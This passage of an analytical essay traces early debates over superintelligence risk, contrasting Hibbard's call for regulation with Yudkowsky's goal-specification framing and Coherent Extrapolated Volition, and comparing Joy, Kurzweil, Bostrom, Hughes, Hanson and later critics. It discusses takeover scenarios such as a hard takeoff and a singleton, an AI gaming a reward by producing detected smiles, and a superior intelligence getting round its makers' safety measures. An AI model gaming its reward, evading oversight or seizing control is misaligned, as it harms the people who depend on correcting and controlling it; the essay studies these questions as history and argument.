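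The diagnosis leaves out other disagreements. A machine rewarded for detected smiles will seek the smiles that are easiest to produce, however long it takes to become powerful. An inspector may fail to understand a design even with ten years to study it. In a later list, which the post *Goertzel on Friendly AI* reproduces, Goertzel himself listed the hard takeoff alongside two separate premises of the Institute's, that a mind picked at random would very probably be unfriendly and that roughly human values in a machine would probably drift away from ours.

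A fast takeoff would also undermine Hibbard's remedy, regulation, but make his worry about who owns the first machine more urgent. Regulators would have no time to react, and no rival or court could catch up with the owner. Yudkowsky therefore needed a reason other than speed to dismiss that worry, and he argued that selfish builders would be incompetent.

### Workability, distrust and the charge of contempt

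Much of Yudkowsky's case was about whether regulation could work, and Hibbard, who trusted governments, answered it on its merits. He replied that designers would have to satisfy the inspectors, and that the government could hire very clever people, as it had for the Manhattan Project. Illegal projects would lose time hiding their computers and staff, so regulation would not necessarily give them the lead. The United States had an economy of about $10 trillion and a federal budget of about $2.3 trillion, and he could easily imagine it spending on that scale once voters were frightened. He called unregulated countries "a disturbing problem" and could only hope that democracies would cooperate and develop advanced AI first. He rejected Joy's prohibition as technically impossible, and he thought regulation would be counterproductive before anyone had come near real intelligence, so in practice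 he was asking for much less in 2003 than his opening message suggested.

He overstated his own side too. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1 because powerful institutions would have motives to compromise safety. Those motives make unsafe AI more likely, but not nearly certain.

Yudkowsky's reply to the draft also showed a distrust of democracy that went beyond whether the draft was workable. He wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy", which gives people only "the illusion of infallibility", and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. He offered Hibbard's draft as an example of democracy's "known bugs", but it came from a scientist rather than Congress, and he had written it in three days and warned that it needed work. The draft is evidence that an intelligent specialist who cares about safety can write a fatal rule, which should trouble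 anyone whose plan depends on intelligent specialists.

Hibbard concluded that the Institute's side showed "contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the general public". He compared them to the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s, and cited two messages. In one, Samantha Atkins wrote that most Americans believe in demons, cannot find Iraq on a map and barely understand simple algebra, and that "the masses" did not deserve Hibbard's faith. Her message plainly shows contempt for the public, but nothing in it indicates that she spoke for the Institute, whose co-founders were Brian and Sabine Atkins.

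The other message is Yudkowsky's on democracy. He attacked legislators who mistake a popular mandate for knowledge, and said that people filled with "the holy indignation of the voters" lacked the humility to survive the Singularity, but he did not call the public stupid. Hibbard cut the beginning of both messages and the end of Yudkowsky's, so the full messages may have been milder or harsher. From the parts he quoted, the charge fits Atkins, while Yudkowsky showed a deep distrust of democratic competence on this one question. Yudkowsky was right that a vote cannot make a bad design safe. But Hibbard had mainly argued that voters should have a say because the outcome would affect their interests, and he had conceded on 11 May that governments might be neither well-meaning nor competent.

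Yudkowsky's aside that he was not given to passing regulations is the best evidence here that his politics mattered, because it describes a general disposition. But if extropian doctrine was behind his position, he had stopped using its arguments. In his surviving replies to Hibbard, he did not appeal to free markets, self-ownership or the freedom to invent, as Max More would have, or say that companies would do better than governments.

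### What humanity would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (May 2004) was Yudkowsky's fullest answer to the question of who sets the values. Hibbard did not prompt the idea, since the 2001 design already drew its morality from what humans have in common. In an SL4 message, probably from 2002, Yudkowsky had also compared a Friendly AI thinking about morality to "an idealized human" doing so.

The proposal starts with a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes. He wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, because he would have asked for B if he had known. Extrapolating a volition means working out what a person would want under better conditions, and Yudkowsky named four of them:

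- People know more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was.
- They think faster, and so find the better plan that another week's thought would have shown them.
- They are more the people they wish they were. Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it, so the killing is not part of his volition.
- They have "grown up farther together", because people change one another's minds and nobody's values develop in a padded cell.

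The AI would extrapolate everybody's wishes in this way and act where the results agree. A strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

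Two days after writing these rules about influence, Yudkowsky decided that they described one way people might live afterwards, not the starting procedure. He wanted that procedure, which he called the initial dynamic, to determine from humanity's extrapolated volition what should replace it. The replacement might be a different AI, a legislature, a constitution or nothing at all. The programmers would therefore not have to get morality right, only build a procedure good enough to determine what should come next.

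This design takes the choice of values away from the programmers. Yudkowsky called them "ordinary shmucks" who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else, and he repeated in *What I Think, If Not Why* that an AI should not have its programmers' favourite ideas as its values, whether libertarianism or socialism. He gave the example of a man called Dennis, who thinks it fair for himself to own the world, and argued that even a selfish person who cannot be sure of being Dennis should want the programmers to ignore such claims. If the design worked, Hibbard's corporations would gain nothing from owning the machine, because it would not serve its owners.

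But only the design changes. No agency or treaty makes anyone adopt it, and the billions of people whose wishes count need not even know that the project exists. Hibbard had ended his draft with a section on the consent of the governed, arguing that people resist changes forced on them and should have control through elected governments. Coherent Extrapolated Volition replaces that consent with a prediction of what people would agree to. Yudkowsky recognised the danger of this in human hands and wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He exempted the AI because "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies". The distinction is reasonable if the machine is what its makers say it is, but the people affected have to trust the makers about that.

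Someone also has to choose this goal over a more profitable one. Yudkowsky gave the same answer as in 2003. He thought that anyone careless enough to choose a foolish goal would probably also fail at the technical problem and kill everybody, so the designer's wishes would make no difference until somebody solved that problem. He compared arguing over what a Friendly AI should value to planning a victory party before there was any prospect of a fight.

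### Hibbard's objection

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, welcomed the new theory's removal of undefined terms he had complained about, but thought it still ignored politics before the Singularity. The theory had a section on not giving people a motive to fight over the initial dynamic. Hibbard found it confused, and took it to mean that people should ignore the politics of AI design because good and evil designers were equally likely to produce an unfriendly AI. He inferred that the Institute would then have to build AI before anyone else, which he thought very unlikely given competitors such as Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense.

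Hibbard also thought the government would take over the project if the Institute did succeed first. In 1977 George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device, and according to Hibbard the government threatened him with prison if he continued or publicised the work. The example shows that officials will act against a small research group on security grounds, although Hibbard noted that the government later largely gave up trying to suppress such research. Such action would not help against a machine that became unstoppable within hours.

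Hibbard's point about failure applies at any speed of takeoff, as long as the attempt fails safely. Extrapolated wishes may not converge, because a prediction covers many possible futures. The system would then shut itself down, as Yudkowsky intended, but that would not protect people from AI that others could still build by other methods. Hibbard's objection that the theory assumes a final state of human history was less fair, because Yudkowsky wanted the system to leave options open for decisions that humanity had not yet made.

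In May 2006, Hibbard asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006) whether the Institute meant to build AI first and have it take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked how anyone would enforce the design except through government. The 2004 paper comes close to the first alternative, because it describes the Institute's hope of launching a superintelligence before anyone else built one that could only improve itself. Yudkowsky could say that such a machine would act on everyone's behalf, but not that everyone had been consulted.

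## Comparing thinkers who shared or rejected the optimism

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about regulation, but also about how machines learn, how fast AI would arrive and how far to trust voters. We can't tell from their quarrel alone which of these differences mattered. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill described a way to sort out such cases, the method of difference. An investigator looks for two cases that are alike in every respect but one. If the effect occurs in only one of them, that difference is the cause or part of the cause. For example, if two people eat the same dinner except that one also has oysters, and only she falls ill, the oysters probably made her ill.

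No two thinkers match exactly, but several people who wrote about superhuman machines between 2000 and 2008 resembled Yudkowsky in some ways and differed from him in others. If optimism about technology and hostility to restricting it were enough to produce the goal-specification framing, writers with both attitudes should have adopted it. If both attitudes were necessary, nobody who lacked one of them should have held it.

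### Joy and the case for giving up knowledge

Joy had spent his career building the kind of technology he came to fear. He co-founded Sun Microsystems, wrote early software that grew into the Berkeley version of Unix, and worked on the ideas behind the programming language Java. He insisted that he was no Luddite and credited the Industrial Revolution with improving everyone's life. His unease began in a hotel bar in autumn 1998, when Kurzweil told him that humans would become robots or fuse with them. Joy had thought sentient robots belonged in science fiction. He read part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book and decided that Kurzweil was understating the danger. He estimated that by 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which seemed enough to make an intelligent robot possible.

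Joy thought the danger lay mainly in self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a nanomachine that copies itself can get out of control from a single release. These technologies would also need no rare materials or large factories, so knowledge alone would let a small group cause mass destruction. Companies were developing them under competitive pressure, and nobody made money by publicising the dangers. Joy also quoted a passage from Kurzweil's book that turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Kaczynski described two futures, neither of which requires a programmer to make a mistake about a goal. In one, people come to depend so heavily on machines' decisions that switching them off would be suicide. In the other, a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and has no further use for everyone else.

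Joy's model for relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. Creating them had taken enormous effort, but rogue states and terrorists could then have copied them easily, so the country was safer not developing them. He knew that compliance would be harder to check for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Inspectors could tell military nuclear work from civilian work fairly well, and atomic tests left measurable radioactivity, but military and civilian uses of the newer technologies are harder to separate. He proposed inspections like those for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, new protection for trade secrets so that firms could tolerate the inspectors, and an ethical code under which scientists would report violations. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

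Joy's plan is weakest on AI because he never said which research to give up. A treaty can ban germ weapons without restricting medicine, but Joy drew no such line in computing, where the same faster chip can run a payroll system or a robot.

Joy also argued against relying on better design, having concluded from twenty years of trying to make computers reliable that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities". He was willing to trust inspectors, whereas Yudkowsky distrusted officials and had high hopes for the best designers. This fits the causal claim, since Joy accepted restriction and did not end up worrying mainly about goals. But he also differed from Yudkowsky about what the machines would do. He feared that they would multiply, and said little about a machine that rewrites its own program. We therefore can't tell from his case whether his politics or his view of the technology kept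 him from seeing AI risk as a problem of specifying goals.

### Kurzweil and the open market

Kurzweil was more optimistic than Yudkowsky ever was after 2001. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted machines of human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. According to Reason (2007), Yudkowsky divided thinking about the Singularity into three schools. The Event Horizon school, following the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, holds that nobody can predict what will happen after greater-than-human minds arrive. The Accelerationists, of whom Kurzweil is the best known, expect technical change to keep accelerating along a fairly regular curve. Yudkowsky's own forecast of a self-improving machine belongs to the third, the Intelligence Explosion school.

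Kurzweil did not expect the first machine of human-level ability to set off runaway self-improvement. He pointed out that the world already had about six billion examples of human-level intelligence, and that a hundred people taken from a shopping mall would not get far if asked to improve the human brain, even with its design in front of them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks human-level ability is enough for a hard takeoff, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky, who assumed a machine that was already good at programming. A hundred AI researchers would be a better comparison for that machine.

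Kurzweil supported some restrictions. He agreed with Joy that researchers should give up some narrow lines of work, such as nanomachines that could copy themselves in the wild, and in October 2005 the two men wrote a newspaper article against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. For AI, however, he preferred an open market in which each step has to find buyers, because he thought this was the most likely way for machines to absorb widely held human values. Hibbard objected to this difference in treatment in his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*. He thought AI was much more dangerous than viruses or nuclear weapons, and saw no reason why it should have weaker safeguards.

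Kurzweil cited Yudkowsky's work on the goal problem, so he knew the framing and took it seriously. Yet he wrote that there was "no purely technical strategy that is workable" against a hostile superhuman AI, because a greater intelligence will find a way round measures that a lesser one devised. He advised fostering liberty and tolerance in human society and hoping that the machines would reflect them. His argument applies to locks and commands, which Yudkowsky also expected to fail, but not obviously to a machine that shares its makers' aims, because such a machine has no motive to evade their measures.

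So an optimist who had read Yudkowsky and wanted governments to leave AI to the market still did not make goal design the main task. If anything, his optimism made him less worried about all the dangers of AI, including the danger from a machine's goals.

### Bostrom and the use of force

Bostrom is the most awkward case for the view that hostility to regulation produced the framing. He was plainly an optimist, and he defined existential risk so that never developing advanced technology would itself count as a disaster for humanity. He rejected the stricter forms of the precautionary principle. He agreed that people must take uncertain harms seriously, but thought rules about who bears the burden of proof easily become "unreasonably simplistic".

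Bostrom was nevertheless willing to go much further than Hibbard in restricting a technology. He described the reduction of existential risk as a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they contribute, so countries will do too little of it unless they share the cost. National laws would not be enough, since a less scrupulous country could carry on. He considered a scenario in which a leading laboratory builds an assembler, a device that constructs objects atom by atom. Dangerous self-copying machines turn out to be much easier to make than defences against them, and other laboratories are close behind. In that case, he wanted an international regime to limit the uses of assemblers for a time and monitor them thoroughly. States that refused to join would first face persuasion and pressure, and then force. He thought the duty to prevent human extinction overrode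 national sovereignty, although it might be right to compensate the people of the country attacked.

But the emergency Bostrom described is about nanotechnology, and he proposed nothing like it for AI. He wrote that superintelligence has dangers "we will have to face at some point no matter what" and wanted it to arrive early because it could help with other risks. His 2002 policy for AI was therefore much closer to Yudkowsky's than his readiness to use force suggests. Later, in *Superintelligence* (2014), he also asked AI projects to collaborate so that they would not neglect safety in a race, and argued that superintelligence should serve all of humanity. But much of the book was still about how to control a single powerful system or give it the right motives.

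His view of the danger also looks broader in his 2002 paper than in his paperclip example of 2003. In the paper he ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct and put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He separately listed futures in which a small group, or one copied human mind that has enhanced itself, controls everything.

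Bostrom held the framing without being generally hostile to regulation, though his case does not show that someone without that hostility would have invented it. His example of a badly programmed superintelligence was the solar-system calculator that Yudkowsky had also used, and he referred readers to the draft of *Creating Friendly AI* for further analysis. His case is mainly relevant to the suggestion that the framing spread because it spared people from accepting restrictions, since he accepted restrictions, even violent ones, and still adopted the framing.

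### Which technology comes first

Bostrom thought the most practical policy was differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He shared Yudkowsky's worry that it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a little cheating does little harm, but a self-copying machine could destroy the biosphere after one breach. Governments and funders may still be able to change the order in which technologies arrive, even if they can't prevent any of them.

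Suppose, with invented figures, that a nanotechnological weapon will be ready in six years and a defence against it in ten, leaving the world exposed for four years. Funding that brings the defence forward by two years cuts the exposure to two years, and rules that also delay the weapon by two years eliminate it. In biology, for example, Bostrom wanted to speed up vaccines and sensors and delay biological warfare agents. He considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral, unless they came from countries "we identify as responsible", which made them an advantage. The principle therefore depends heavily on who decides which countries are responsible.

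His argument for an early superintelligence applies the same idea. If a superintelligence made all nanotechnology research ten times faster, the four years of exposure would shrink to about five months. Having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception is that nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy human brains into computers, if that was the safer route to superintelligence. Yudkowsky had used nearly the same argument in 2001 for developing AI before nanotechnology.

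Under Yudkowsky's policy of selective support, people would back the technology they preferred and leave the others alone, while Bostrom wanted to slow some of them as well. Later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom placed his principle under the heading of technological relinquishment and described it as a call to "retard" harmful technologies and "accelerate" beneficial ones. A funder can slow a technology without a law by no longer paying for it, but in 2002 Bostrom also wanted better surveillance, partly so that governments could enforce necessary regulation. In a footnote he admitted that dictators could use it too, and favoured a form in which citizens can watch the agencies that watch them.

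Within AI, the principle could mean speeding up safety research and slowing research that only makes the machines more powerful. Yudkowsky could accept the first half. He had a reason to reject the second that was unrelated to liberty, because he thought delay would let more careless developers catch up as computers improved. Joy would have rejected much of the principle's reliance on protective technology. He thought that shields against nanomachines or engineered germs would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop, and that a nanotechnological immune system might attack the biosphere. Choosing between Joy and Bostrom requires deciding whether defences can be safer than the weapons, which is more a question of engineering than of politics.

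### Hughes and the licensing of superpowers

Hughes, the sociologist who defended an egalitarian transhumanism, shared the optimism and wanted a strong state. In *Why democratic transhumanism*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list on 25 April 2001, Hughes (2001) argued that liberal and social democratic thought shares with transhumanism the hope that people will develop their abilities to the full. Yudkowsky had circulated the draft of *Creating Friendly AI* a week earlier. A transhumanist politics that was not hostile to government was therefore available in the same circle at the same time.

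Hughes (2002), in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, wrote that most transhumanists had until very recently been libertarians, and tried to win them over. He argued that nanotechnology, genetic engineering and AI could cause catastrophes if soldiers or terrorists used them or if they reproduced in the wild. Libertarians would usually leave such risks to insurance and lawsuits, but no insurer can cover the destruction of the biosphere, so only governments could protect against it. He also feared that automation would put people out of work and that the rich would buy better abilities for their children. He claimed that such dangers had already led Max More to move away from libertarianism and endorse preventive government policies. The essay is dated December 2002 but describes a conference held in 2003, so Hughes must have revised it, and the claim about More may also date from after 2002.

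Hughes addressed AI directly in September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute organised. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) said that superhuman AI was likely and probably very dangerous. It might magnify the "malicious and stupid intents" of the people who designed or controlled it, or it might develop aims of its own. He called Friendly AI a good project but thought it would mainly teach us how to make friendly humans, since people with vast power also have to be accountable. He also doubted that good motives would last, and showed a cartoon in which a robot swears on Wikipedia's entry for "honor" not to kill anyone, then leaves to edit the entry.

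Hughes doubted that the danger would come from a single AI that someone had designed and confined. His example was the Storm Worm, a network of up to two million infected computers that attacked security researchers who tried to examine it. Nobody thought it was intelligent, but he feared that software might evolve in the world's networks until it was as troublesome as rats or feral dogs. He wanted governments and security firms to watch for such programs, and he pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which about forty countries already limited trade in supercomputers and some software. Since people need a licence to drive a car and only governments may own nuclear weapons, he suggested that perhaps only governments should own a superintelligence above a certain level, and that some technologies might need to be banned. He acknowledged that international police might need powerful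 AI to catch powerful AI, and he was not sure that people could control it any better than a soldier controls an elephant in battle.

He had no firm view on a hard takeoff. To people who expected a machine to become godlike in seconds, he answered "Well, okay, maybe" and added that somebody would then have to prevent it. His programme is weakest here, because a licensing office cannot act within seconds. His wider concern with makers, owners and networks makes most sense if the law has time to work.

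### Hanson and the single machine

Robin Hanson came from much the same intellectual circle as Yudkowsky. In 1994 he published an essay in the magazine *Extropy* on what would happen if people learned to copy human minds into computers before they could build AI. He expected huge economic growth, but also that cheap copying would push wages down towards the cost of running a copy. He also criticized regulators, at least over the approval of medicines. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the hard takeoff in a long series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, later collected as a book.

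Hanson expected rapid change. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he noted that farming and then industry had each made the world economy grow many times faster. If the same thing happened again, he thought, the economy might double in weeks instead of about fifteen years. But he expected the growth to spread across many firms and countries that traded with one another, as earlier growth had. He thought it unlikely that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources would outgrow all the others combined.

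Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the case of Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who demonstrated the mouse in the 1960s. Engelbart had hoped that his team would use its tools to build better tools, then use those to build even better ones. Hanson observed that this had sounded like a way to gain a runaway lead, yet the team had not taken over the world. Yudkowsky replied that the tools improved only a small part of the work, because the team's brains stayed the same. He argued that an AI that improved its own thinking would also get better at making further improvements.

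He also thought that a gradual rise was unlikely once the loop closed. A simple model shows why. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further improvements of the same size, progress stops after a total of ten (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9)), including the first. If each leads to 1.1, the total grows without limit. Only a figure very close to 1 gives steady growth. The model assumes that this figure stays fixed, though, and Hanson could answer that improvements usually get harder to find and that a project tends to buy most of its improvements from outsiders.

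Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about what intelligence consists of. In a post called "I Heart Cyc", Hanson praised Douglas Lenat's project, under way since the 1980s, to enter an enormous stock of common-sense knowledge into a computer piece by piece. If a mind is capable mainly because it knows a great many things, many people have to collect that knowledge and rivals can share it. Yudkowsky thought capability came mainly from a few deep insights into a mind's design, which one laboratory could find and use to pull away from the rest.

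Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about power. In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson argued that people who believe the winner will take everything come to see all their rivals as enemies and have little reason to cooperate, so the belief can help create the conflict. Yudkowsky replied in "Singletons Rule OK" that a good singleton would be nothing to fear. A singleton is a single decision-maker at the highest level, which could be a world government or a friendly superintelligence. Hanson would not accept a plan that put one project in charge. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he said that people should care less about whether robots share their values than about whether robots obey the same laws. This is almost the reverse of the goal-specification framing, and it came from a technological optimist who did not much like regulators.

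### The cases side by side

| Thinker and date | Attitude to technology | Attitude to restriction | Expected takeoff | Where the danger lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Long an enthusiast, now afraid | Wants relinquishment with inspections | Intelligent robots by about 2030 | Self-replication, commercial competition, small groups with knowledge |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Optimist | Rejects bans and regulation | Weeks or hours | The goals of one system |
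| Bostrom, 2002 | Optimist | Accepts treaties and force for nanotechnology, not proposed for AI | Possibly sudden | Wrong goals, a small group's choice of goals, misuse of nanotechnology |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Strong optimist | Accepts narrow limits, wants an open market for AI | Gradual, from 2029 to 2045 | Engineered viruses, nanotechnology, AI without human values |
| Hughes, 2007 | Optimist | Wants monitoring, licences and perhaps bans | No firm view | Makers' intentions, machines' own aims, evolving software |
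| Hanson, 2008 | Optimist | Critical of drug regulators | Very fast growth across a whole economy | Competition without limits, projects that seek total victory |

The entries simplify a good deal. Hanson's attitude to restriction is the least certain, because he and Yudkowsky argued about growth and power and said little about law. His entry on competition also draws on a 1998 paper, cited by Bostrom, about a race to colonise space in which the winners put all their resources into sending out more colonists.

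Kurzweil and Hanson shared the optimism but did not adopt the framing, so optimism alone was not enough to produce it. Kurzweil also wanted governments to keep out of AI, so even the two attitudes together were not enough in his case. This refutes the simplest version of the causal claim, but the attitudes may still have had an effect. The optimism might have narrowed the view only of people who already believed that one machine could quickly become unstoppable, and neither Kurzweil nor Hanson believed that.

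Hanson and Yudkowsky come closest to the matched pair that Mill asked for. They shared a hopeful view of technology, a low opinion of regulators, a circle of acquaintances and a blog. They disagreed about whether one system could outpace the rest of the world and whether its goals were the main problem. Bostrom and Hughes are a looser pair. Both were transhumanists willing to see governments restrict dangerous technologies, but Bostrom took a sudden superintelligence seriously and gave goals more weight. Both comparisons suggest that the forecast of takeoff mattered more than the politics. In his *SIAI critique*, Hibbard recorded that Goertzel had explained the 2003 dispute in much the same way.

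Hibbard expected a slow takeoff and still put an AI's values first, so a concern with goals does not depend on expecting a hard takeoff. That expectation is more closely connected with the further belief that a single system's goals will determine the outcome, which makes it seem unimportant who owns the other systems.

A defender of the causal claim could also argue that optimism produced the forecast of a hard takeoff, which in turn produced the framing. Hughes came close to this argument in 2007, when he accused believers in the Singularity of a bias like that of religious millennialists, who expect sudden salvation. He mocked the idea that "three guys in their shorts in some AI computer lab" would solve the world's problems. But Kurzweil and Hanson were optimists too and did not share the forecast, so optimism alone would not explain it either.

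Six cases can't support much more than this. Only Yudkowsky and Bostrom come near to framing AI risk as a problem of specifying goals, and there are fifteen ways to pick two people out of six. A trait that exactly two of the six shared by chance would therefore have a one in fifteen chance of matching those two. With five unrelated traits of this kind, the chance of at least one perfect match is about 29 per cent (1 − (14/15)⁵). The six are also not a random sample, since they are famous partly for disagreeing with one another in interesting ways.

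The six also did not form their views independently. Joy became alarmed after meeting Kurzweil, and Kurzweil's website republished the reply to Joy that More wrote for the Extropy Institute, with a link to Kurzweil's own reply. Bostrom thanked Joy, Hanson and Brian Atkins in the paper that cited Yudkowsky. Hughes spoke at the Institute's conference, and Hanson gave Yudkowsky a place to write. Anthropologists call this lack of independence Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who pointed out in 1889 that neighbouring peoples may share customs because they borrowed them. Much of the agreement between Bostrom and Yudkowsky about goals may be borrowed in the same way. The disagreements are somewhat better evidence, because Hanson and Kurzweil knew Yudkowsky's argument well and still did not accept it.

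The most useful case is missing: somebody around 2001 who expected a hard takeoff, disliked new technology and trusted governments to control it. Optimism would look irrelevant if such a person had also concentrated on goals, and important if she had called for an international halt instead. People who disliked technology had little reason to read the mailing lists where enthusiasts discussed self-improving machines, so few of them would have met the idea in a form they could take seriously. Optimism may have had its largest effect by affecting who joined the discussion, which a comparison of people who did join can't detect.

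## Historians' and critics' explanations, and the technical alternative

Historians and critics have studied how transhumanists presented themselves to the public, who paid for their work and which political traditions they drew on. Much of this writing explains why people wanted a superintelligence or why funders took an interest in it. Only some of it helps explain why Yudkowsky and others looked for the danger in the machine's goals.

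### Warnings as advertising

The most suspicious account is Mollie Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism* (2023), a draft chapter she wrote as a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp. She calls effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each donated dollar, a Trojan horse for transhumanism. Working from published writings and grant records, she argues that by the late 1990s the Extropians' libertarianism and open enthusiasm were a liability to transhumanists who wanted academics and policymakers to take them seriously. In her account, some of these transhumanists began to present their favourite technologies as life-saving charity, while others emphasised the dangers and called for safety research but still wanted the technologies. She describes this as "inverting" transhumanism's techno-optimism.

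On her account, a warning can work as an advertisement. A promoter who admits his project's flaws protects it from harsher criticism, an effect she calls inoculation. By describing how superintelligence could go wrong, he also makes it sound imminent, slips in his own idea of a good outcome, and offers himself as the person to manage it.

Her best evidence of a deliberate strategy is *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, in which Hughes told transhumanists that they would win more support if they took safety seriously and accepted government action. At least one leader, then, saw that talking about safety was politically useful. But Hughes dated that essay eighteen months after the Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI*, so Yudkowsky can't have been following this advice in 2001. Yudkowsky also rejected the government action that Hughes recommended.

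Gleiberman also quotes the Institute's 2002 fundraising appeals, in which it asked where else a small donation would do more good and proposed smarter-than-human AI as a direct way to solve cancer, AIDS and world hunger. If Yudkowsky had taken up the warning to make his project respectable, he would presumably have led with it when asking for money. In the appeals she quotes, the Institute instead promised benefits, a year after he had described a machine that dismantles the solar system. She chose them to illustrate the charitable pitch, so the Institute may have mentioned the danger elsewhere on the same pages. Still, he seems to have worked out the danger before anyone was using it to raise money.

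Gleiberman's evidence is stronger for later years. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism, gave $30 million to OpenAI, whose ChatGPT later set off a race to build larger models. Open Philanthropy also supported the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel under the heading of AI safety. Abbeel co-founded Covariant, which makes robots to replace warehouse workers. The grants show that money meant for safety helped to build AI, but not that anyone intended this, and Gleiberman allows that the funding may have sped up AI inadvertently.

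Her theory is also hard to test, because it counts both transhumanists' praise for a technology and their warnings against it as promotion. To tell a sincere warning from inoculation, we would need a situation in which the two lead to different behaviour. A sincere person who concluded that nobody could make the technology safe would want people to stop building it, while a promoter would find a reason to continue.

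Gleiberman is more persuasive about remedies. Bostrom told an interviewer that superintelligence would happen unless some cataclysm destroyed us first, so the only question was how to make it happen under favourable conditions. Gleiberman answers that society could decide not to build it. She finds it odd that he treats the machine as inevitable and yet counts never building it as a catastrophe. The two claims are compatible if a permanent halt is unlikely but would be very bad. Someone who thinks superintelligence is both inevitable and worth having has two separate reasons to dismiss a ban, and refuting one leaves the other. This helps explain why transhumanists preferred better design to prohibition, though not why they thought the design problem was about goals.

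### What the size of the future implies

Gleiberman traces much of the movement's later ethics to Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom estimated that colonising our supercluster of galaxies one second earlier would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. He concluded that someone who wants to maximise the number of worthwhile lives should still care far more about reducing the risk of extinction than about speed, although the estimate seems to favour haste.

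If the usable future lasts a billion years and each year of delay loses an equal share of it, a delay of ten million years loses one per cent of the total. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains about as much. Any realistic delay would be far shorter than ten million years and so would lose far less. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses this reasoning to argue against technology leaders who want to hurry. If humanity loses a new galaxy with each year of delay, it could lose the whole cosmos through extinction, so the prudent course is to develop AI slowly until the existential risk is negligible, for example under 0.001 per cent per century.

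So the values Gleiberman criticises don't by themselves lead to haste, but they do rule out giving up the technology forever, because that would lose the same future. Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp attacked this feature in *Democratising Risk* (2021), which called the most influential way of studying existential risk the "techno-utopian approach". They objected that it mixes the study of human extinction with the contested moral view that humanity fails if it never reaches a technologically advanced future. They wanted researchers to study the two separately, and to give more people a say in what to do about the risks.

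Their criticism applies to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, but it has less force against the worry about goals. Someone who rejects space colonies and posthumans may still not want a machine to kill everyone to make paperclips. Gleiberman cites Cremer and Kemp for the more relevant point that if AI is coming whether we want it or not, the only choice left is between safe and unsafe AI, and nobody asks whether to build it or who benefits. That describes the goal-specification framing, and Cremer and Kemp's remedy would reopen both questions.

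### Several kinds of liberalism

The political theorist Apolline Taillandier doesn't treat transhumanism as one movement with one strategy. In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), she studied mainly American sources from the 1960s onwards on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and superintelligence. She found three pictures of the posthuman future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. They involve different liberal ideas about what drives history, including the unlimited liberty of individuals to remake themselves, the market's ability to organise knowledge, and the rational adding-up of individual interests over the long term.

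The first two ideas are easy to find in More's doctrine, which includes self-ownership and an argument about prices. Yudkowsky's later plan to extrapolate and combine everyone's wishes looks much more like the third. This suggests that politics influenced which goal he chose for the machine more than it influenced his reasons for thinking that the machine's goal was the main problem. A socialist who accepted those reasons would still have tried to specify a goal, though a different one.

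In a further essay, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative visions. The libertarian vision centres on revolutionary change, the liberal on gradual improvement through the ethical use of enhancement, and the conservative on reducing existential risk so that intelligence and civilisation survive. She has also separated the libertarian from the liberal strand in work with the political theorist Duncan Bell. Her history makes it harder to blame the framing on extropian libertarianism, since the people most concerned with extinction had moved towards preservation. It does help explain who welcomed the warning. A transhumanist who already thought in terms of the total interests of all future people was ready to take seriously a danger to all of them, and had less reason to dwell on who would dominate whom along the way.

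### TESCREAL and its critics

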